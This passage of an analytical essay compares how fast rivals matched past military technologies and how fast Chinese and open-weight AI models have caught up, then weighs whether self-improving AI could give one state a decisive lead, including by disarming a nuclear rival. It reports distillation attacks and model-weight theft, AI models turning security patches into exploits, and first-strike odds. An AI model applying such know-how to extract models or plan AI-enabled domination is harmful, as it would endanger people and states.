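American officials expected China to take longer to develop a stealth fighter than it did. In 2009 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, said that China was projected to have no fifth-generation aircraft by 2020. After China's J-20 appeared, Cheung (2011) forecast in *The J-20 Fighter Aircraft and the State of China's Defense Science, Technology* that the aircraft would need another five to ten years to enter service, and it took less than seven.

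China has since put more than 300 J-20s into service and builds about 120 a year, according to the website National Security Journal, which also says the Pentagon expects roughly 1,000 by 2030. The United States built fewer than 200 F-22s, but it and its allies also have more than 1,000 F-35s.

The quality of the J-20 is harder to judge. Gilli and Gilli doubted that China had made much progress with the aircraft's sensors and software. Two years later, ISIC's *China's Development of Advanced Fighter Technology* (2021) reported that observers regarded the J-20's radar as comparable to the F-22's. It agreed with Gilli and Gilli about the engines, which were probably still too weak even after China had begun to replace Russian models with its own. In 2025, Gargagliano's *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* rejected the idea that either country had caught up. Outsiders cannot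 settle the question because no J-20 has fought an F-22 or an F-35, and the two air forces may not be able to settle it either.

China may now move ahead in the next generation of fighters. It flew two new tailless combat aircraft in December 2024, while the American equivalent, the F-47, was not due to fly until 2028. CAPSS (2025), an Indian air-power institute, expects China to be the first to put a sixth-generation fighter into service. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission concluded in *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls* (2023) that China was no longer only a "fast follower" and led in several military technologies.

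Gilli and Gilli were therefore right that China could not catch up quickly through theft, but the experience it gained by doing the work itself seems to have helped it develop later aircraft faster. Their prediction that China would not erode American technological superiority "any time soon" now looks weaker. So does Mauro Gilli's claim in the 2019 interview that basic countermeasures significantly limited what drones could do, because cheap drones have since done a lot in the war in Ukraine despite jamming. Goldman and Andres's view fits such simple weapons much better than it fits stealth fighters, whose software is one of the hardest parts to copy.

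### Why stealth lasted longer than radar or the bomb

Brow, an American air force officer, compared Britain's early-warning radar with atomic weapons and stealth to find out why some advantages last. He looked at the political situation, scientific and industrial capacity, secrecy, and how well the holder integrated the technology into its forces and strategy. He concluded that integration and the political situation mattered most.

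Integration gave Britain an advantage with radar in 1940, and it later gave the United States one with stealth. The United States combined stealth with precision weapons so that a few aircraft could attack many important targets at the same time. Integration made less difference with atomic weapons, because both superpowers built their whole strategy around them.

Secrecy helped only for a while. The United States hid its work on stealth so well that rivals did not know it had solved the main problems. But once a country uses a weapon, others know that it works and start working on a response. Brow attributed stealth's roughly twenty-year advantage partly to the collapse of the Soviet Union, the rival it was designed to fight. He also noted that its value against the Soviet Union remains speculative because the United States never used it against that country.

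Brow assumed that any serious competitor must have industry, so he ranked it below integration. That makes industry a precondition, not a minor factor, and his data show that states with roughly equal resources can compete while much weaker ones cannot. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of American dominance after 1991 from the weakness of the countries that might have copied stealth.

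A much larger study, Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System*, supports the idea that the distribution of power affects how fast technology spreads. It examined the adoption of twenty technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over about two hundred years. Countries adopted them faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. Milner and Solstad argue that governments facing strong competition fear falling behind, so they are more willing to overrule domestic groups that would lose from the change. The finding is consistent with slow copying in the 1990s, when the United States had no equal. But the study covers mostly civilian technologies that other countries could buy, so it provides little evidence about how long a secret weapon would stay unmatched.

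### Countermeasures that came before copies

Great powers with comparable industry matched the weapons they cared about most within about five years. Stealth aircraft and the American battle network took far longer to match. In at least four of the seven cases, a useful countermeasure came before the copy: mines and torpedoes against battleships, night bombing against British radar, the Soviet army against the atomic monopoly, and Serbia's air defences against the F-117.

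These countermeasures limited the leader's advantage without removing it, as have the radars that China has developed against stealth. A stealth aircraft's shape deflects short radar waves away from the receiver, but it works less well against waves nearly as long as the tail or wings. The Los Angeles Times' *China stealth jet is no reason to boost U.S. defense spending* (2011) pointed out that long-wave radars could detect even the F-22 at considerable distances. However, long waves give only a rough position, which is usually enough to warn the defenders but not to guide a missile.

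An analyst quoted in Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) said that Chinese military writers expect too much from such sensors, which are vulnerable to jamming and poor at separating aircraft from background clutter. Chinese air defences are still dangerous to stealth aircraft, mainly because China has linked its radars and missiles.

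## How long leads in AI have lasted, 2019–2026

Rivals in AI have usually caught up with each other in less than a year, whereas great powers typically took about three years to match each other's most important weapons. In February 2019 the American company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fluent text, and held back the full version for fear of misuse. Two graduate students at Brown University released their own copy that August. GPT-3, announced in May 2020, was far more expensive to train, and Meta took almost two years to release a model of the same size.

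Meta's model was "open-weight", meaning outsiders could obtain its weights, the billions of numbers set in training. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, so Chinese models and open-weight models lag behind the best closed models by similar amounts of time.

### Measuring the lag

Researchers measure leads in AI by combining the results of many tests into a single score. They take the best Chinese or open-weight model on a given day and check how much earlier the leading American or closed model reached the same score. Epoch AI, a research institute, used this method and found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

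| First to reach the level | Rival's match | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | First Chinese model to pass it, May 2024 | 14 months |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 5 months |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
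| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 2 months |

The rows come from four groups of researchers using different tests, and the choice of tests can change the estimated lag considerably. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, calculated the eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but DeepSeek's own results implied only two months.

CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

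1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

and CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On its scale, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times better. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

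GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 were almost level on school mathematics competitions, where both scored above 95 per cent. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and DeepSeek V4 only 44. Developers can train their models more easily on tasks that resemble a public test than on tasks they have never seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on public ones and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Models with similar scores can therefore be many months apart. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global (2026).

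As of early December 2026, the best Chinese model is about three months behind on public tests. On private tests and hacking, most of the latest estimates of the gap are between four and eight months.

It is less clear whether the lag is still shrinking. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that open models have taken about half as long to catch up in each of three periods since 2022. But they chose different tests for each period, and three periods are a small sample. Epoch AI put the average lag for open-weight models at three months in October 2025 and four months for early 2026. The lag is shorter than it was after GPT-4, but it has fluctuated without a clear trend since the beginning of 2025.

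A one-month lead also represents a larger gap in ability than it used to. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the older kind of model. At the older rate, GPT-4's 14-month lead equaled about 7 points. The average gap in early 2026 was 8 points, so the gap in ability had not narrowed even though open models were fewer months behind.

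### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent "reasoning" model. OpenAI had trained it by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering, which made it much better at mathematics and programming. The company hid most of this reasoning from users and published little about the method.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's o1-preview, and published its weights and a paper explaining how to train it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts R1 as a match for o1-preview. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scored above o1-mini, a smaller model from September, and below the full o1 from December. Cloutier and colleagues think R1 fell short of o1-preview and that DeepSeek caught up only with an updated version in May, after eight and a half months. The estimated lag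 is therefore about twice as long under one choice of tests as under another.

DeepSeek seems to have rediscovered much of the method independently. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, it published the training technique it later used for R1, in which a model answers the same question several times and learns from the answers that beat the group's average.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, came even closer. Moonshot launched it as an online service on 23 October 2026. That day, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it ranked ahead of every American model except Claude Opus 5.5 on one widely used index. Raschka, using a related index, found it level with Claude Fable 5.1. The lag was 52 days counting to the online launch, or 64 days counting to the release of the weights on 4 November. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days, because a lag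 grows daily until the follower releases something better.

### How the methods spread

Published research is the oldest way for rivals to learn a leader's methods. Google's researchers described the transformer, the design behind all these models, in a public paper in 2017. Even a partial description can be enough for rivals to nearly catch up. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Just knowing that something works also helps rivals decide where to spend their effort.

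Researchers who change employers take unpublished methods with them, as Samuel Slater took the design of British spinning machines to America. But the leaders also gain from researchers moving. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for prices, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

The most disputed channel is distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers of distilling Claude and attributed 151 million exchanges to a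 single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). American agencies made similar accusations against six firms that month.

Anthropic competes with these companies, and neither its figures nor the government's show how much the practice helped. Epoch AI estimates that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. Distillation works less well when the copy is much smaller than the original. On a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5 per cent, a distilled model of nearly the same working size scored 62.1, and the smallest distilled model scored 33.8.

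Distillation also cannot explain everything. In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Fable 5 had been public for only about five weeks when Kimi K3 appeared, so it can hardly have contributed to more than the last stages of training.

Stealing the weights would reduce the lag to almost nothing. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta started sharing them with approved researchers. Anyone with suitable chips can run a stolen model, whereas stolen aircraft designs are of limited use without the right factories and experience. The thief would still need its own researchers to build the next model.

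### Chips and export controls

Computing power is the main barrier to catching up. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu (the developer of the GLM models) combined. AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments rather than the final training run, so a company with few chips can test fewer ideas. Even if such a company learned a rival's method on the day of release, it might need three months to train a model using that method.

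Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. An emigrant can't rebuild an advanced chip from memory, as one could a spinning machine. But DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on the H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules. The United States banned sales of the H800 to China in 2023. Chinese companies have also smuggled some chips and rented others through cloud services. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

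The controls have not stopped Chinese developers from catching up to within months, and may have encouraged them to use chips more efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored almost as high as GPT-5 five months later. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and distillation may account for some of the difference in computing power.

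Chinese companies remain short of chips. Epoch AI guesses that the overall gap in computing power has changed little. In April 2026 it expected export controls to keep Chinese developers' lag from narrowing much for two or three years. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said the lag may be widening. The controls have probably kept Chinese developers further behind than they would otherwise be, but nobody can say by how many months, because American companies also have much more money to spend.

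### Models kept inside the company

All these comparisons measure from the date a company releases a model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, 218 days before release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. The first Chinese model to pass it came about 21 months after that training ended. Cloutier and colleagues also estimate that Anthropic waited about 114 days before releasing Fable 5 to the public. The follower also takes time to release its model, so only the difference between the two companies' delays adds to the lag.

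A company can also restrict a model to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. On the private programming test in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Mythos Preview scored 80 per cent and GLM-5.2, released two months later, scored 42. Withholding a model also makes distillation much harder. The true gap may therefore be several months larger than the gap between public models, though Chinese companies could be holding models back too.

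### Horowitz's forecast

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) argued that AI would spread quickly between armed forces if private companies led its development and military uses resembled civilian ones. Being first would then bring only a limited advantage. He saw two possible exceptions, if military uses were hard to derive from civilian technology or if only the richest countries and companies could afford the computing power.

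Horowitz was writing about programs built for single tasks, but his argument also fits the spread of general-purpose models between the United States and China. Cost has kept most other countries from building their own, though they can still download Chinese models. In May 2025, Mistral Medium 3, from France's leading AI company, scored 135 on Epoch AI's index, while the best American model at the time scored 147.

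There is little public evidence about military uses, and hacking is the closest use that researchers have measured. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a large gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models at the most difficult stage. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the American models gained full control of the program in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

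A model that is months behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Epoch AI put GLM-5.3's hacking ability six to seven months behind that of the best closed models.

These lags don't measure how quickly a country puts AI to use. Horowitz points out that the British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first wanted it mainly for spotter planes, so the American and Japanese navies gained far more from it. Similarly, a country that matches the best model within three months may take years to reorganise its businesses or army around it. A shortage of chips also limits how many copies of a model a country can run at once.

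Being behind at the frontier does not necessarily slow a model's adoption, because businesses often prefer a cheaper model that is good enough. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that America's strategy of having the best models could be losing ground to cheap, open ones. But American companies can download the Chinese models too, so the benefits are not confined to China.

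## Whether self-improving AI could outrun imitation

Unlike an atomic bomb, an AI system can help its owner design a better version. If AI did most of that design work, a lead of a few months might matter far more than it has so far. This is the main reason to think AGI could break the pattern of earlier technologies, which rivals of similar strength eventually copied or countered.

The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, in a passage that Ord (2026) quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Good reasoned that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines.

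AI differs from a battleship in two more ways. Training a leading model takes a vast number of chips, but copying it takes almost no time, so its owner can run as many copies as the available chips can support. Those copies can also work on submarines, vaccines or machine tools, which could turn a lead in AI into a lead in many technologies at once.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the research effort AI could supply was growing about 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers was growing by about 4 per cent. The paper imagines starting with 100,000 AI researchers as good as human experts. At 25-fold annual growth, this workforce would match the world's roughly ten million human researchers in about a year and a half. At the fivefold growth of the paper's conservative scenario, it would take just under three years.

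More researchers do not bring proportionally more progress, because ideas get harder to find and people duplicate one another's work. In the model that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, technology *A* grows at a percentage rate proportional to

*S*^0.75 × *A*^−2.4,

where *S* is total research effort. Effort must rise about 21-fold to make progress ten times faster, and then by 40 per cent a year to keep it there. Over a decade that comes to roughly a 600-fold increase. Their conservative scenario has a ten-million-fold increase, so they think a century of technological progress in ten years is likely.

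In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Dario Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. Amodei thought they might then turn their temporary lead into a durable one, because AI would help to make smarter AI. If China did get the chips, he thought it might take the lead itself by directing more talent and money to military uses.

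Leopold Aschenbrenner was less cautious. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he wrote that if an intelligence explosion is rapid, "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive". In those months the leader might go from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it.

### What a six-month lag would be worth

Suppose a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, *L* months behind. If capability doubles every *T* months, the leader's capability divided by the rival's is always

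2^(*L*/*T*).

Growth could also be hyperbolic, which means that it speeds up so much that capability would reach infinity on a fixed date. In the simplest case, capability is proportional to 1 divided by the time left until that date. With *t* months left, the ratio is

1 + *L*/*t*.

No real process reaches infinity, so growth must slow at some point. The last three rows of the table cover cases where capability doubles every month at first and then levels off smoothly at the same ceiling for both sides.

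| Path of AI progress | Moment | Leader's capability ÷ rival's, with a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every twelve months | Any | 1.4 |
| Doubling every month | Any | 64 |
| Hyperbolic | Six months left | 2 |
| Hyperbolic | One month left | 7 |
| Levelling off | Leader halfway to the ceiling | 32 |
| Levelling off | Six months later | 2 |
| Levelling off | Twelve months later | 1.02 |

Nobody knows which path AI would follow, and these models don't predict it. They show that a lag which hardly matters at one speed of improvement can matter enormously at another, but that the gap closes once the leader runs out of improvements to make. The leader would have to use its advantage before then, for instance to stop its rival's programme, which is how Bostrom thought a short lead could become permanent. The gap could also stay open if the limit on improvement depended on computing power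 and the leader had more of it.

AI software may still have a lot of room to improve, since MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation as a person to learn. But Ord points out that rapid self-improvement could stall long before that room is used up, because of a shortage of training data or the limits of the method it started with.

The importance of a ratio of 64 also depends on what it measures. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Having 64 times as many AI researchers would be a large advantage, but it would not necessarily produce weapons that are 64 times better.

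### How fast the loop can turn

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that runaway growth is harder to achieve than the usual equations suggest. AI improves in steps, and each new system takes time to design, train and test. Ord calls this the *generation time*. If it can never fall below some minimum, only a limited number of steps fit into any finite period, so growth cannot become infinite within that period, however large each step is.

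In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, considered what would happen if AI did the research needed to make computers faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the AI would then run twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would be complete in four years. But if a new generation of chips always takes at least three months to make, the time between doublings stops shrinking and growth becomes an ordinary, though very fast, exponential.

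How far a rival trails in capability depends on how many generations fit into its lag. If each generation doubles capability and takes three months, a rival six months behind has a quarter of the leader's capability. If each takes one month, the same rival has a sixty-fourth.

Some parts of the self-improvement loop are slow. Ord notes that a new kind of chipmaking machine can take decades to develop, and a better way of training models takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that alone would soon stop producing gains. Ord thinks growth could plausibly accelerate until each generation took as little time as possible, continue at a high but steady rate, and then level off. If a rival stayed a fixed time behind, the leader's advantage would rise, hold steady for a while and then shrink.

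Even with a floor of this kind, the process could still be fast and dangerous. If AI made all AI research ten times faster, without an intelligence explosion, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old speed.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

All these figures assume that the rival stays the same number of months behind. Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar assumption in 2019, when he argued from history that gradual progress could also produce a decisive advantage. He supposed that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. He thought a thirty-year technological lead would have been enough to dominate the world during and after the original, so a lead of between about four months and three years would be enough in the faster version. Leads of that length are fairly common, and Kokotajlo expected that the front-runner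 could keep one for several years by hoarding its discoveries.

Kokotajlo later withdrew that last step in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), explaining that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage.) Two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart stay three seconds apart, although the distance between them grows as they speed up. But if a strong wind supplies nine tenths of both cars' acceleration, the distance grows only slightly while both go much faster, so the gap in seconds shrinks.

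The wind stands for discoveries that everyone can use. If they make everyone progress ten times faster and the leader has no more secrets than before, a three-year lead shrinks to less than four months. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as extending it to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century.

He still thought a short lead could be decisive, and that a single company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start. His critic Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubted a company could do this but agreed that a major country might.

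With this correction, secrecy matters as much as speed. So far AI companies have shared a great deal, willingly or not, through published papers, departing staff and the outputs of their models. A company that kept its best AI for its own research would cut its rivals off from much of this.

### Theft, chips and factories

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether a small lead would be decisive even if it lasted. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. AI at level 30 might give its owner a decisive advantage over a rival at level 15, but not over one at level 29. The numbers are only illustrative, but a leader six months ahead would have to gain a level every twelve days to be 15 levels ahead.

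One reason a rival might stay close to the leader is that each improvement from extra computing power and data costs more than the last, which makes catching up cheaper than pushing ahead. Better algorithms might avoid this problem, especially if each new system finds them faster than the one before.

A rival could also steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level security scale, on which only level five would stop a determined attack by a leading state. They doubt that a company could reach level four or five within a few months. A self-improving model would also be more useful to a thief, because it could build the next model itself, given enough chips.

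Computing power also limits the leader. AI companies already use most of theirs for experiments, and a million new AI researchers would have to share the same chips. An intelligence explosion could continue only if AI found much better software without running many more experiments, or if it helped design and build more chips, which is slower.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that software improvements alone would keep accelerating. For that to happen, each doubling of research effort would have to at least double the software's performance. They cite estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues that past software research has generally met this condition. It is much less certain that future research would, and many technologies help their own designers without setting off accelerating progress. The first successful plain-paper photocopier, the Xerox 914 of 1959, presumably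 saved time for Xerox's own engineers, but it did not lead to ever-faster improvements in photocopiers.

Other technologies would speed up unevenly. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science, where researchers can do most of the work by reasoning or simulation. Drug trials and particle physics would speed up less. They still expect a century of progress in a decade, partly because their conservative scenario would give more than three centuries' worth if progress depended only on thinking.

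That margin offers less assurance of winning a war, because a new missile or submarine needs physical tests and a factory, and an army needs it in large numbers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that progress in robotics has been comparatively slow, so AI may not speed up production as much as design. Hacking tools are the main exception, since a country can copy them as easily as it can copy the AI that wrote them.

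### The evidence by late 2026

AI already does part of the work of improving AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) wrote in October that the world was arguably in the early stages of an explosion, because coding agents had become crucial to AI engineering. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

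The best Chinese model is now about three months behind the leading models on public tests, less than the average lag of the previous few years. This is evidence against the idea that any use of AI in research makes a lead grow. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen once AI could do nearly all the research. The leading companies may also have a larger lead in models they have not released.

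Ord shows that growth measured over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. If some measure of capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, it would be growing faster than any exponential but might never become hyperbolic. Ord suggests that governments require the leading companies to report their generation times, which would at least show how quickly each round of self-improvement was happening.

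### A faster version of electricity

A middle view between an explosion and business as usual is that AI will resemble earlier general-purpose technologies, only faster. Pruet and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, point out that such technologies have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons did. The marine chronometer, a clock that let ships work out their longitude, served commercial navigation, but it also let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them.

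Pruet and colleagues do not commit to this view. They contrast AI that improves gradually as countries put more resources into it with AI whose abilities jump abruptly. They also describe a "spiky" AI that is extraordinary in a few narrow fields, such as hacking, and less impressive elsewhere.

Their example of military planning suggests that steady improvement could still produce a sudden advantage. Some moves, such as rerouting supplies, look good until one thinks far enough ahead to see the trap. If one side's AI can plan ten steps ahead and the other's only nine, the first can set traps at the tenth step that the second cannot detect. This weakens Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's point about neighbouring levels of capability, at least for some tasks.

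So far, events fit the middle view better than the idea of an early runaway lead, and the middle view also explains why a country might gain little from being first. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, compared AI to "a bounteous feast" in front of someone whose jaw is wired shut, telling Pruet and colleagues that its effect on the armed forces depends mostly on how well they absorb it.

But the middle view is a better guide to the years before AGI than to those after it, since AGI might not have to wait for people to learn how to use it. Laws, budgets and official timetables would still cause delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a key American meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator had to give 15 days' notice. A country that was six months ahead of its rival in developing AI but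 took a year longer to put it to use would start using it six months after its rival.

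## Whether rivals could still counter or deter a state with AGI

A lead in AI lasting years might not let a country impose its will on a rival with nuclear weapons, but Leopold Aschenbrenner expects that it would. In Situational Awareness, his 2024 essay series, he estimates that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in technology in 1991, and says it lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He argues that if superintelligence produced a century of military progress in less than ten years, a lead of two or three years would give a similar advantage.

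Iraq made basic mistakes that a better army might avoid, and it had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects that a state with AGI could counter a rival's nuclear weapons too, using better sensors to find even the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones to sabotage nuclear forces from inside the rival's country, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

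Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, sets out what a disarming strike would involve. The attacker would have to:

- prevent the victim from launching its missiles on warning of the attack
- find and destroy its submarines
- find and destroy its mobile launchers
- destroy its missile silos
- intercept any missiles that survived
- overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons

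Pimpale argues that these tasks are physically possible but have been too expensive, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads, so a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

The cost estimate looks optimistic. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 49 to 69 per cent of their money on research, development and administration. If AI did all of that for free, their costs would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold cut would also require production to become 70 to 80 per cent cheaper. Pimpale expects some of this reduction, because many components are expensive mainly to design and test. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. But Pimpale's example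 of an interceptor whose price falls from $10 million to $100,000 needs a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would only bring the price down to $1 million, the same as the missile it has to stop.

### The odds of destroying everything

Suppose a country has 100 nuclear weapons on separate launchers, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent.

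| Chance of destroying each weapon | None of 100 survives | None of 300 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 97% |

The result depends heavily on how much retaliation the attacker would accept. If the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of the 100 weapons, there is a 98 per cent chance that no more than three survive, so a leader willing to lose three cities would have much better odds than one who was not.

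The attempts would probably not be independent either. If every failure had the same cause, such as a fault in the attacker's central computer, the chance of destroying all 100 weapons would rise to 99 per cent, and in the other 1 per cent of cases all 100 would survive.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a simple model of the decision. Let *V* be the value of a successful first strike, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, *I* the cost of attacking and π the probability of success. Attacking beats doing nothing only if

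π > (*D* + *I*) / (*V* + *D*).

If retaliation would be 100 times as bad as victory would be good, an attack is worthwhile only if the attacker is at least 99 per cent sure of success. With a 37 per cent chance of success, victory would have to be worth at least 1.7 times the damage from retaliation. The required chance of success is lower if the leader expects to be attacked anyway, which makes a crisis more dangerous than a calm period. The paper assumes that a state with AGI would face no retaliation, which is the point in dispute.

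### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Radar satellites can detect the wake of a moving submarine in some conditions. Pimpale also proposes satellites with lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light and might find even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Satellites would detect a submarine only some of the time, so underwater drones would have to follow it. The radar satellites could also look for mobile launchers. The attacker would then have to hit everything within minutes, before the victim could react.

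According to an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, the defender could use underwater drones as decoys that imitate a missile submarine, and AI will probably help with hiding as much as with finding. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, lists other options in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025): choosing patrol routes at random, keeping bombers in the air, or moving submarines to a large lake, where hostile ships could not follow. One suggestion is Lake Qinghai in China, but it is only about 30 metres deep, so lidar might find a submarine there quite easily.

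Fearon also cites Edward Geist's argument that combining data from many sensors may be too hard for any computer when the enemy uses enough decoys. Such results usually concern the hardest possible cases, and a good approximation is often much easier, but an attacker who needs 99.99 per cent certainty can't rely on one.

The weakness in the sceptics' case is that rivals may not have time to adapt their forces. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines will take from 2020 to 2031 to build, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast, it would make a century of ordinary progress in a decade. Defenders would have to rely on measures they could introduce quickly, such as decoys and a higher state of alert.

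### Missile defence

Aschenbrenner's example of successful missile defence is an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which defences reportedly stopped 99 per cent. If the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the three that got through could have destroyed three cities.

As in the Cold War, a shield would work better after a first strike, and combining the two is the most plausible way for a leader in AI to escape retaliation. But if the strike has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 single-warhead missiles and the shield stops 90 per cent of the rest, there is still about a one-in-ten chance of losing at least one city.

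Fearon suggests that instead of using missiles, the defender could smuggle small nuclear weapons into the attacker's country in advance, as traffickers do with drugs, or send them into ports on underwater drones. The attacker would have to be sure it had found them all. Hidden bombs would be much cheaper than a new missile force, but extremely dangerous in peacetime, because someone might steal one or set it off by accident.

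In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider whether a weaker state could, as a desperate alternative, threaten to cause a nuclear winter (severe global cooling) by exploding a hidden nuclear stockpile on its own territory. This threat is less convincing because most models of nuclear winter depend on smoke from burning cities, and explosions in a remote place might not produce enough.

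### Attacking command systems

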